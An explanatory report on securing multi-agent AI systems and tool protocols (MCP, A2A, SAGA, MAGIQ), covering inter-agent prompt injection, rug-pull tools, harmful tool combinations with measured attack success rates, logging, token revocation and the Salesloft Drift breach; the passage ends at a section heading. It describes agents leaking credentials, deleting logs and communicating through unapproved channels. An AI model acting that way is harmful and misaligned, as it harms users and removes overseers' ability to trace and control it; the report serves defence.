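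The handover also hides where the text came from. A system such as CaMeL can track the source of each value inside one agent. But the assistant can't see inside the visa agent, so it can't tell which sentences came from the web page and which from the visa service's own records. The safest approach is to treat the whole answer as untrusted. The assistant's enforcement point could then let the answer affect the travel dates but not decide who receives money or private data.

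*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies of attacks between agents. Triedman and colleagues demonstrated control-flow hijacking, in which hidden instructions lead a coordinating agent to send part of its task to a malicious agent. Since 2024, other researchers have studied how a rogue agent's output spreads through a group of agents. To find where defences fail, Wang and Zhang follow a traceable token through four stages, checking whether it has reached an agent, stayed in the system, passed to another agent or led to an action.

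Avizheh and colleagues don't give success rates for these attacks, so their list is evidence of what researchers have made agents do but doesn't show how often current models would do it. Wang and Zhang's stages also show why testing one agent alone can mislead. An agent that passes on a hostile instruction without obeying it would seem safe in such a test, but the next agent might obey it.

Checks on A2A messages can't protect agents that communicate in some other way. METR (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unapproved channel.

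### Asking for permission partway through a task

An agent may discover during a task that it needs more authority. For example, if the visa agent needs approval to pay a fee, it can change the task's state to "authorization required" and explain why. The assistant can ask the user, negotiate or refuse. If the assistant is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request to that agent.

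If the approval includes a credential, sending it back down the chain could expose it to every agent along the way. By default, the requesting agent must receive it by a separate route. Agents can agree to use the chain anyway, but the specification then recommends encrypting the credential so that only the requesting agent can read it, and also ensuring that no other agent can use it. Ghumare adds that the change of state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and that agents must not assume a credential for one interruption covers later messages in the same task.

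However, the agent requesting permission also writes the explanation, and several other agents may pass it on before the user sees it. In Yan's study, people approved many actions they had not requested when a single assistant asked them directly. When a request passes through several agents, users may be judging one from an agent they have never heard of.

### SAGA's gatekeeper

In A2A, each agent applies its own rules about whom to accept. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) propose a system that lets users control which agents can contact theirs. It relies on a central service, the Provider, which keeps a registry of users and agents and enforces each user's contact rules (*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, 2026).

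To reach the visa agent, the travel assistant first contacts the Provider. If the visa agent's owner allows the contact, the Provider gives the assistant a one-time key, which the assistant uses to get an access token from the visa agent. The token works only for a limited time and number of requests, after which the assistant must get another key from the Provider. If an attacker takes over the assistant, these limits restrict how much they can do with the current token.

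SAGA's designers used ProVerif, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove basic security properties of its messages. MAGIQ, a paper by Avizheh and four colleagues, points out that SAGA has no formal security model for how users' policies are defined and enforced. Two of those colleagues, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, also helped design SAGA.

### How MAGIQ counts messages

MAGIQ, from May 2026, also uses a Provider but gives owners more control. They can set four limits for an agent:

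- which agents it may contact or answer
- how many sessions it may take part in
- how many messages it may send in each session
- how long it may stay active on a task

MAGIQ also uses cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Avizheh and colleagues cite a draft NIST recommendation to deprecate today's common public-key methods from 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

To enforce the message limit, MAGIQ uses a chain of hashes. Suppose the traveller lets the assistant send the visa agent three messages. The assistant starts with a secret value, s₀, and applies a hash function H three times:

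s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)

The traveller's software signs s₃ together with the number three, and the assistant sends the signed values to the visa agent. The assistant includes s₂ in its first message. The visa agent hashes s₂ and gets s₃, which confirms that the message is within the traveller's limit. The assistant includes s₁ in the second message and s₀ in the third. For a fourth message, it would need a value that hashes to s₀, which isn't feasible to find if the hash function is good.

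MAGIQ's actual chains also include the session's identifier and the other agent's identity in each hash, so a corrupted assistant can't use the same chain with two agents. The visa agent has a chain for its replies. If the two owners set different limits, the lower one applies. Each message after the first also includes a code computed with a key that the two agents share, so the recipient can detect changes.

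An assistant that coordinates several agents needs a separate chain for each. With a total of 30 messages and three agents, for example, each chain could allow ten. MAGIQ uses a Merkle tree to combine the ends of all the chains into a single hash, so the owner signs once rather than once per chain.

### What MAGIQ's proof covers

Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ's security in the Universal Composability framework. They define an ideal system that enforces every rule perfectly, then prove that an observer, even one with a quantum computer, can't feasibly distinguish MAGIQ from it, including when other protocols run at the same time. In their model, messages stay private, agents can't exceed their owners' message limits, and altered, replayed or reordered messages fail. They also say that anyone can verify which agent sent a message and who owns that agent.

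The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Users and the authority that issues their certificates are trustworthy, and trusted hardware protects the users' signing software.
- The Provider follows the protocol and stays available. It may learn who contacts whom, and the paper doesn't analyse how much it learns.
- The agents' clocks agree closely enough to enforce time limits.
- An attacker corrupts agents only before the protocol starts.
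- At least one of the two agents in a session is honest. Two corrupted agents can ignore the session's limits, and a single corrupted agent can ignore its own time limit.

The assumption about when corruption happens fits AI agents poorly, because prompt injection often occurs partway through a conversation. If the injection changes only what the model writes, the surrounding program can still follow the protocol and enforce the limits. But if the attacker also gets the agent's keys during the session, the proof no longer applies.

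MAGIQ doesn't check whether a message is safe to act on, and a single permitted message can contain a hostile instruction. A message limit can still reduce the risk, because it gives an attacker fewer attempts.

### What this protection costs

Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ's costs with SAGA's:

| Measurement | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, on the owner's side | 0.015 seconds | 36 seconds |
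| Provider's computing time per session | 1.46 milliseconds | 2.96 milliseconds |
| Data sent to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Data sent per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Added time per task with two agents | 0.165 seconds | 0.176 seconds |

Registration happens once for each agent, so the 36 seconds matter little. The setup messages are larger mostly because of quantum-resistant certificates and signatures. The added time per task is mainly the wait for the Provider to reply. The researchers estimated this wait from published network measurements for an assistant in Europe and a Provider on the US West Coast.

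In tests, newer models took between 7 and 30 seconds to handle calendar, email and writing tasks. The paper states that MAGIQ accounted for well under 2% of the total time, but its figures give slightly more than 2% for the fastest runs. With three agents, the time MAGIQ added rose to 0.336 seconds. These experiments measured speed and data use, not resistance to attacks, so the case for MAGIQ's security rests on the proof.

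Getting organisations to join may be harder than handling this overhead. In MAGIQ, the traveller and the visa service would both have to register their agents with the Provider, which allows contact only if both owners have authorised it. This could work well for a company and its regular suppliers, but a visa service that answers questions from the public can't list every traveller's assistant in advance.

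## How are an agent's actions traced and its access withdrawn?

If the traveller finds a charge for the wrong flight, the assistant's operator and the airline need to work out what happened. If an agent caused the mistake, they may also need to cut off its access before it makes another. Surapani and colleagues say that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

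### What one record should contain

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, inputs, delegated scope, time, and evidence of where the content behind it came from. The NSA wants logs to include the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Here is a record of the Tokyo booking along these lines, with invented details. It also includes the tool's version and the enforcement point's decision:

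| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:52:07 UTC |
| User | Traveller account 7719 |
| Agent | Booking sub-agent 12, started by the travel assistant |
| Delegation | Book the chosen flight once, at €940, before 15:00; part of a grant for one return trip up to €1,200 |
| Tool and version | Airline booking tool, version 2.4 |
| Values sent | Flight, dates, passenger name, €940, payee |
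| Source of the values | Price from the airline's search tool; payee from the operator's approved list |
| Decision | Allowed under payment rule 6 |
| Result | Booking confirmed, with a hash of the confirmation |
| Trace ID | c41e…09ab |

If the traveller complains that the flight cost too much, the operator can compare the €940 with the limit in the delegation. If the dates are wrong, the operator can check the values sent to see whether the mistake happened before or after the call reached the airline. The hash lets the operator keep the full confirmation elsewhere and later show that nobody has changed it. The record leaves out the access token, because anyone who read the log could use it.

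According to the NSA, many MCP implementations log nothing or only basic operational data. A log entry showing that a booking tool ran successfully would not settle either complaint. Logs should also include refused calls, since a series of authorization failures may be the first sign of an attack.

Keeping every record is also impractical. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long reasoning and repetitive context produce huge logs in which it is hard to find anything useful. But operators who discard too much can't always recover it by rerunning the task, because a model may act differently on the same prompt. Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

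### How a trace identifier links records

The booking leaves records with the assistant's operator, on the airline's MCP server and in the airline's reservation system. A shared trace ID links them:

1. The assistant generates a trace ID when the traveller's request arrives. It records its own piece of work, called a span, which has an ID too.
2. It sends both IDs with its call to the airline's MCP server.
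3. The server records a new span under the same trace ID and lists the assistant's span as its parent. It then passes the trace ID and its own span ID to the reservation system, which does the same.
4. A monitoring program collects the spans and arranges them in a tree, which shows what led to what.

Web services already have a standard format for trace data. DZone describes its main field, `traceparent`, as a single string containing a version, the trace ID, the parent span's ID and some flags.

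The July 2026 MCP revision specified where these values go in a request and fixed their field names. Some developers were already sending the values, but the MCP proposal for the change warned that others might choose different names, which would break the links. According to the MCP announcement of the release candidate, with the names fixed, a trace can follow a tool call from the host application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls.

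This is a convention for developers who want tracing, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog lists it as a minor change. The protocol's Ruby development kit, for example, passes the values through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system, according to its documentation. Langfuse, which sells tracing software, says that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. The revision also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and directs developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces and logs.

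Other July changes also help with tracing. A server may now ask the user for something only while processing a client's request, so investigators can connect every such prompt to a request. The tool's name now also appears in a header, outside the message body. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the final release, says that gateways can use such headers without reading the body, which should make it easier to log which tool each request called. Clients should now also name themselves on every request, but a program can give any name, so a log should take the caller's identity from the verified token.

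A trace ID isn't proof by itself, because it has no signature and a hostile program can copy or invent one. It also helps only if each company keeps its records and agrees to search them when another company asks.

### Why an accurate log can mislead

If a thief uses the assistant's bearer token, the airline's log will contain the names of the traveller and the assistant, because the token belongs to them. The same names will appear if a hostile web page misleads the assistant. This is why the logs looked legitimate in the procurement scenario. According to the guidance, detection tools generally look for unusual behaviour, so they may also miss an attacker who uses a trusted identity.

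Other fields can reveal the problem. A thief will probably connect from an unfamiliar network address, but a misled assistant connects from its usual one. In the second case, investigators need to know where the values came from, for example that a bank account number was taken from a web page.

An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy evidence, as the update agent did when an insider asked it to clean up the firewall logs. The guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, so another program has to keep the records. It also recommends requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and comparing agents' reports with logs from independent systems.

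In the guidance's accountability scenario, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong even though no attacker is involved. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision within a limited scope. Their logs are fragmented and their reasoning is opaque, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The organisation then struggles to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

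The same thing could happen with the Tokyo trip. A retrieval agent returns a fare for the wrong month, the planning agent picks it because it is the cheapest, and the booking agent pays the correct price to the correct airline. Each agent's log shows a completed task. A trace ID would put the three steps in order, but finding the error requires a record of what each agent received and passed on. The guidance recommends a unified log of all exchanges between agents. A company can keep such a log for its own agents, but when its assistant consults another company's visa agent, it can record only the question and the answer.

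### Withdrawing access, step by step

Suppose the operator decides that the assistant is no longer safe to use. The protocols help with some of the work:

| Step | What the protocols offer | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Requests to cancel a task | Shutting down the program and reversing finished actions |
| Revoke its tokens | Expiry times, but no required way to cancel an MCP access token early | Using whatever revocation method each authorization server offers |
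| End access held by sub-agents and connected services | Separate tokens for separate services, which limit where each one works | Knowing which tokens exist and cancelling each one |
| Replace secrets | No help with fixed API keys | Finding every key the agent held or could read, and issuing new ones |
| Remove it from registries | A way to mark a server as deleted in the official MCP registry | Updating the company's own lists and checking that other services follow them |

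**Stopping the agent** comes first because a running agent could otherwise request new tokens or pick up the replacement secrets. But shutting down the assistant may not end a long task it started on someone else's server. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that cancellation under MCP's Tasks extension is cooperative, meaning the server honours the request when it can. The July revision also removed the request that listed a client's tasks, because servers couldn't safely limit the list without sessions. An operator who wants to cancel everything must therefore have kept every task's ID. Cancellation also doesn't reverse a ticket purchase that has already gone through.

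**Revoking tokens** has to include refresh tokens, or the agent can exchange one for a new access token. If the airline's MCP server looks up each token with the authorization server, a revoked token can stop working at once. If the server only checks the token's signature and fields, a revoked token may keep working until it expires.

**Sub-agents and connected services** are easy to miss when withdrawing access. The airline's MCP server may have its own token for the partner's loyalty programme, and that token can remain valid after the airline cancels the assistant's token. The operator could find it using the recorded chain of grants that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. If credentials expired when the job ended, the operator would have fewer to find and cancel.

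**Secrets and registries** take longer to deal with. The operator has to replace the agent's own keys and any others it could read in emails or files. The guidance also advises organisations to compare their registry of approved agents regularly with the agents actually running, which catches agents that somebody removed from the registry but never shut down.

If an attacker has copied the tokens, however, the operator should revoke them first, because stopping the agent won't stop the attacker.

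### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It could connect to 58 other products, according to CyberScoop. One was Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. In August 2025, an attacker used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker didn't need to mislead Drift's model, because the tokens worked without the model.

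Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* includes the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the attack. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker also stole secrets, which may explain how the attacker then got into Drift's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. There the attacker obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

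From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The attacker's main aim was to collect more credentials, according to Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

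Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". At the time, the known thefts were limited to Salesforce. Google later found that the attacker had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Cutting off the access took several stages:

| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace |
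| 28 August | Google announced that the theft went beyond Salesforce; it revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brought Drift back, and continued restoring its connections to other products |

Salesloft first said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. After the 28 August finding, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The 20 August revocation had therefore been too narrow. Clari/Salesloft cut off OAuth access by replacing the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, because Clari/Salesloft couldn't do it for them.

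The infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its own case. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from other logs.

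The revocation came three days after that export, and Cloudflare learned of the attack only on 23 August. Cancelling the tokens prevented further access but couldn't recover the data. Some customers had pasted logs, passwords or tokens into their support cases, so Cloudflare searched the stolen text and replaced 104 Cloudflare API tokens it found there. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disabled the Drift account, disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, and gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it.

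There was so little time to react that an automatic limit would have been more useful than a person watching the logs. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of network addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat any other address that used a Drift token as suspect. A rule accepting Drift's tokens only from the known addresses would probably have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded, and Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

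Some companies had less access to withdraw. The security company Sophos (2025) reported that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

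## Where do gaps appear between the stages?

The Drift tokens that gave an attacker access to Salesforce accounts were genuine, and nobody had revoked them yet. A token check could confirm which connection they belonged to, but not who was holding them. Other checks in the operational chain have similar limits. Gaps appear when a later stage relies on an earlier check for something that the check never established:

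| Earlier check | What it established | What a later stage may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A registry lists a tool | The publisher controls the account or domain in the tool's name | The tool is safe |
| A service authenticates a caller | Which account and program the request belongs to | The caller may do what it asks |
| An organisation authorizes an agent | The agent may do a certain job | The agent's output is true |
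| A log records an action | Which credential the caller used | The person named in the log wanted the action |

### What goes wrong at each handover

A tool that passed an honest review can still become malicious later, as in a rug pull. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tests servers that are benign at first and then change the structure, meaning or scope of what they provide. The six leading agents it tested were substantially susceptible, to a degree that depended on the kind of change. The paper also tests a monitor, which made deceptive attacks less successful but could only detect the problem when a server withheld its service.

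An authenticated caller can still have too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking. If an intern asks about the director's week, the calendar service correctly identifies the bot and returns the director's appointments. Stale permissions, like those in the customer-support scenario, lead to the same mistake.

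An agent that is genuine and authorized can also be wrong. The visa service's agent, for example, may give the wrong entry rules. The guidance warns that agents with access to sources may still answer from the model's knowledge, often without making this clear. It recommends confirming critical details against several sources, which for a visa could include the government's website.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another invented example of misleading logs, similar to the procurement scenario. Hidden instructions in a project's issue lead an agent to leak a developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history, but the log shows only ordinary tool calls.

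### From a planning fault to a compromised agent

The guidance from the Directorate and its partners describes a longer scenario in which planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate work to one another and choose their own tools. The Tokyo trip could start to go wrong in the same way. The planning agent keeps requesting "better options", the overloaded flight search stops responding, and the retrieval agent returns a made-up fare.

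The guidance doesn't match its advice to the steps of the scenario, but much of it fits:

| What happens | Check that could have broken the sequence |
|---|---|
| A small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand off vague subtasks | Fixed bounds on planning and strict rules for handovers |
| Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources | Limits on the number of calls and on running time |
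| Parts of the system fail, and agents produce invented results | A rule that agents stop and report uncertainty to a person |
| Other agents accept those results as true | Confirmation of critical details from other sources |
| An agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool | An approved list of tools and versions |
| The tool sends back harmful instructions and compromises another agent | Checks on tool responses and on the actions that follow |
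| False information spreads, and sensitive documents are exposed | Authorization for every request and isolation between agents |

These checks address different failures. A limit on calls would be easy to add and could stop this sequence early, but an agent can select a bad tool even when its planning is sound. Authorizing every request could protect the documents however the trouble began, but it wouldn't correct the invented fare or restore the flight search.

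According to the guidance, the failures come from the system's interconnected structure and not from a single bug. But the agents in the scenario lack strong validation or guardrails, so a check is weak or missing at nearly every step. The scenario shows how a fault can spread when nothing stops it, but it doesn't show that sound checks would also fail.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

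An agent can also cause harm when each of its actions is allowed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. An agent may routinely need to do both, so a rule against either would interfere with its work. The danger comes from the sequence, which an enforcement point can't detect if it examines only the current call.

An agent can cause harm by combining information, even if it sends nothing. Suppose a personnel tool reveals salary totals only for groups of at least five people. An agent requests the total for a team of six, then the total for the five members other than the manager. The tool permits both requests, but subtracting one total from the other gives the manager's salary.

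Database designers have long known about this problem. Surapani and colleagues call the agent version "aggregation inference" and note that the old remedies, such as adding random noise to answers, don't transfer well. Those remedies were designed for statistical questions about one fixed dataset, whereas an agent combines emails, calendars and locations in ordinary language. A personal assistant could work out a relationship that none of its tools disclosed, but much of its usefulness comes from putting facts together.

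### How common are tools that can be combined?

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tools could take part in one kind of harmful combination. As in the GitHub leak, the agent takes in hostile text, reads private data and sends that data out, but each step can use a tool from a different server, and none of the servers is malicious.

The researchers collected 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from three public lists. They used a language model and human reviewers to find candidates, then ran those tools to confirm what they could do. They found 487 tools that could bring in outside text, 406 that could read private data and 190 that could send data out. Some tools had more than one of these abilities, so the total was 1,062 tools (8.7%). Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) offered at least one of them.

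The tools that Zhao and colleagues call exploitable may be working as intended. A file reader, for example, is supposed to read files. Only two tools had all three abilities, so someone reviewing tools one at a time would have little reason to reject most of the others. There are also about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool from each group (487 × 406 × 190), too many to test in advance, though few of those combinations will ever be installed together.

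The researchers then tried ten combinations in Cursor, with ten attempts each. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The tenth combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a music collection. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together naturally.

These tests ran without a human approving each action. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically, so the setting is realistic for many people but not all.

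The attack's success depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested one combination further, using five client programs, three wordings of the attack and seven model settings. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while the other five settings each leaked data at least once. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. Still, 75 failed attempts don't rule out a small risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, all 75 would still fail 47% of the time (0.99⁷⁵).

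The sample covered only servers that users could run from ready-made packages. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to get, which limited testing. The results therefore provide little evidence about remote company servers, where a combination could expose much more.

### What happens when more servers are connected?

A widely repeated figure, a 78.3% attack success rate when an agent had five MCP servers, suggests that connecting several servers is extremely dangerous. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) credits the finding to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, but links to another company's blog as the source. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a study by other researchers, reports the same figure for the same number of servers.

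In that study, an attacker controlled one of the servers. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so 78.3% isn't a good estimate for today's agents. The increase is more informative than the rate. Each extra server gives the attacker more tools to misuse, even if that server is secure.

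Maloyan and Namiot also measured what it costs to keep servers apart:

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding the exchange stopped most attacks but kept the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Asking the user seems like a good compromise if people refuse the right requests, but participants in Yan's study approved many actions they hadn't asked for. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced the attack success rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

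### Seven requirements for an agent's authority

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements meant to keep an agent's actions within the authority that a person gave it. Applied to the Tokyo booking, they look like this:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the booking |
|---|---|
| Attributability | The airline can verify the chain from the booking sub-agent back to the traveller |
| Explicit delegation | The grant states the permitted operation, recipient, purpose and time |
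| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received |
| Limits on combined actions | The task limits what agents may do or learn by using several tools together |
| Validity over time | Authority ends if the traveller cancels, even if the token hasn't expired |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent program checks the payment before it happens |
| Tamper-resistant records | The traveller can trace the charge and dispute it |

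The review identifies runtime enforcement and limits on combined actions as the main unsolved gaps. For runtime enforcement, several research systems already check calls before they run, but no standard requires every call in every agent framework to go through such a check.

Limits on combined actions are at a much earlier stage. Surapani and colleagues compared the requirements with ten families of mechanisms, including OAuth, sandboxes and information-flow tracking of the kind CaMeL uses. None fully met the requirement to limit combined actions, and nothing they reviewed could limit an agent's total use of information based on its assigned task. These ratings are judgements about the literature they reviewed. Two of the researchers separately rated 70 pairings of requirement and mechanism, and initially disagreed on nine.

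Surapani and colleagues also applied the requirements to three ways of building an agent system. MCP with OAuth and Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock Agents both check individual calls reasonably well, but neither limits combined actions. An illustrative A2A workflow between two organisations met none of the seven requirements, even partially. That workflow is a composite of protocol features, so it isn't evidence about any particular company. The researchers trace many of the failures to components passing each other a credential but no description of the task.

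### How much do extra layers help?

The NSA argues that security has to cover the whole chain as a continuum, partly because a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. AgentWard applies this idea to the five stages of an agent's run. Zhang and colleagues say that each layer should assume the earlier ones may have failed, so that something approved at one stage can still be stopped at the next. They also want the layers to use different methods, because one trick could otherwise defeat them all.

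Extra layers of defense help less when they miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, two layers together miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and three miss 0.1%. If all three layers rely on the same model and the same attacks get past it each time, together they still miss 10%.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of all attacks exploit a weakness that the layers share and get past every one of them. Each layer independently misses a further share of the remaining attacks, for a total of 10%. With *n* layers, the chance of missing an attack is:

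0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

| Layers | No shared weakness | Half of each layer's misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, the layers after the second add almost nothing. Removing the shared weakness would help far more than adding a sixth layer.

A shared credential can be just as damaging as a shared model. If one administrator's key controls the list of approved tools, the payment rules and the logs, a thief with that key can defeat all three protections. AgentWard's layers also pass risk assessments to one another, which can help them connect faint warning signs. But if a later layer reuses a wrong assessment without checking it, it will repeat the mistake.

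*MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of open-source MCP servers, suggests that weaknesses cluster. Of the repositories with weaknesses in prompt handling, 78% also had weaknesses in their tools. This points to a common cause only if tool weaknesses are less frequent in the other repositories. Even without a common cause, an attacker who finds both weaknesses in the same repository can use them together.

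The multiplication also applies only to the layers that an attack has to pass through. A hostile hotel listing never goes through the registry's publisher check, and the thief with Drift's tokens never had to get past Drift's model. A company can therefore protect all four stages and still have only one layer of defense against a particular attack.

False positives can also add up across layers. If three layers each independently block 5% of legitimate actions, only about 86% get through (0.95³). Users may then switch some layers off.

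There is little direct evidence on how well protection across the whole chain works in practice. Of the 50 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 were about attacks and 12 about defences, but only three were audits and two covered operations. They found that most defences address one part of a system and that few papers connect these defences across the system's lifecycle.

### The case for concentrating on the point of action

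A company with limited time could reasonably put most of its effort into the enforcement point that checks each action. Hostile text can reach an agent through a tool description, an email, a web page or another agent, and nobody can list every route. But to spend money or delete a file, the agent has to make a call that a program outside the model can refuse.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which this works well. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks this without having to recognise the invitation as hostile. It blocks the salary lookup because the task covers only the calendar, and it blocks the email because the user never delegated sending anything.

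This defence still needs facts from the earlier stages: who made the request, what they delegated and where the recipient's address came from. No single location has both those facts and complete control over the action. The email service can verify the token and detect an outside recipient, but without more information it has to allow all outside emails or block them all. The program coordinating the agent can compare the email with the user's request, but a sub-agent might bypass it by contacting the email service directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

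The enforcement point can't stop some other failures. It can't correct a false visa answer that the assistant merely repeats to the traveller. It also couldn't have stopped attacks using the flaw in mcp-remote, which let a malicious server run commands before the agent had called any tool.

Where developers should focus first depends on the system. Surapani and colleagues say that developers can start with attributability, runtime enforcement and records for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation. They say all seven requirements become critical when agents find new tools as they work and delegate across organisations. Chen and colleagues also prioritise architecture over making the model resist hostile prompts, but their wider list of decisive controls includes isolation, the origin of data and day-to-day governance.

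Zhao and colleagues' experiments come closer than the guidance's scenario to supporting the NSA's stronger claim, that separate checks don't make a system secure even if each one is sound. The tools worked as intended, and a review of each one would probably have found nothing wrong. But the experiments had no enforcement point examining the sequence of calls, so they don't show that harm can occur when every necessary check is present. An enforcement point that recorded the agent's access to private data could have blocked it from sending that data to a stranger, even if other stages were less well protected.

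## Who is responsible for each protection?

Someone has to build and run each check, and often several parties could do it. In the gym case, the booking system's developers could have made it check whose place the assistant was cancelling, and the assistant's developers could have made it ask Andrew first.

The table shows what five parties can do at each stage of the operational chain. Makers of agent software build the program around the model, such as a desktop assistant. Deploying organisations run agents for their staff or customers. In the last row, a visa service that offers its own agent counts as a tool publisher.

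| Stage | Protocol designers | Tool publishers | Makers of agent software | Deploying organisations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | Define what a tool listing contains | Describe tools honestly and announce changes | Ask for a new approval when a description changes | Approve tools and versions | Check who published a tool |
| Proving identity | Set the sign-in rules | Check the token on every request | Protect tokens and check who issued them | Limit what each agent can access | Read the consent page |
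| Carrying out the task | Define how a server asks for confirmation | Check inputs and who owns the record | Check each call outside the model | Set spending limits and approval rules | State limits and refuse unexpected requests |
| Communicating with other agents | Define how agents identify themselves | Check callers and label outside text | Treat answers as untrusted | Choose which agents may make contact, and log the exchanges | Say what the agent may share |

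Many of these protections need two parties to act. A publisher can announce a changed description, but that does little good if the agent's software doesn't show the change to anyone. Users have the least control, because they can judge only what the software shows them. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the dialog kept the stolen text out of view.

### What the official documents ask for

The Model Context Protocol specification leaves most of the security work to the people who build with MCP. A draft of the July revision says that users must understand and consent to all data access and operations, and that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool. It also says that MCP can't enforce these principles itself, and that developers "should" build consent and access controls into their applications. The "must" in these principles has no formal force either, because it is in lower case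 and the specification gives the word that force only in capitals.

The NSA thinks this leaves too much open. In its view, MCP spread faster than its security model developed, and its safety now depends on careful implementation more than on guarantees in the protocol. The agency wants clearer specifications, but it also tells organisations that adopt MCP to add controls of their own. They should:

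- group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle
- filter outgoing traffic
- scan their networks for MCP servers that nobody approved
- choose servers that still have maintainers, which many popular ones lack

An organisation can do all of this without a publisher's help. The NSA also recommends signed messages, but these require the publisher's help because the server at the other end has to check the signatures.

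The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance covers agents in general. It treats agent security as part of ordinary cyber security and divides the work by phase. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The guidance also tells organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. No section is addressed to individual users.

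### Should agents do only low-risk work?

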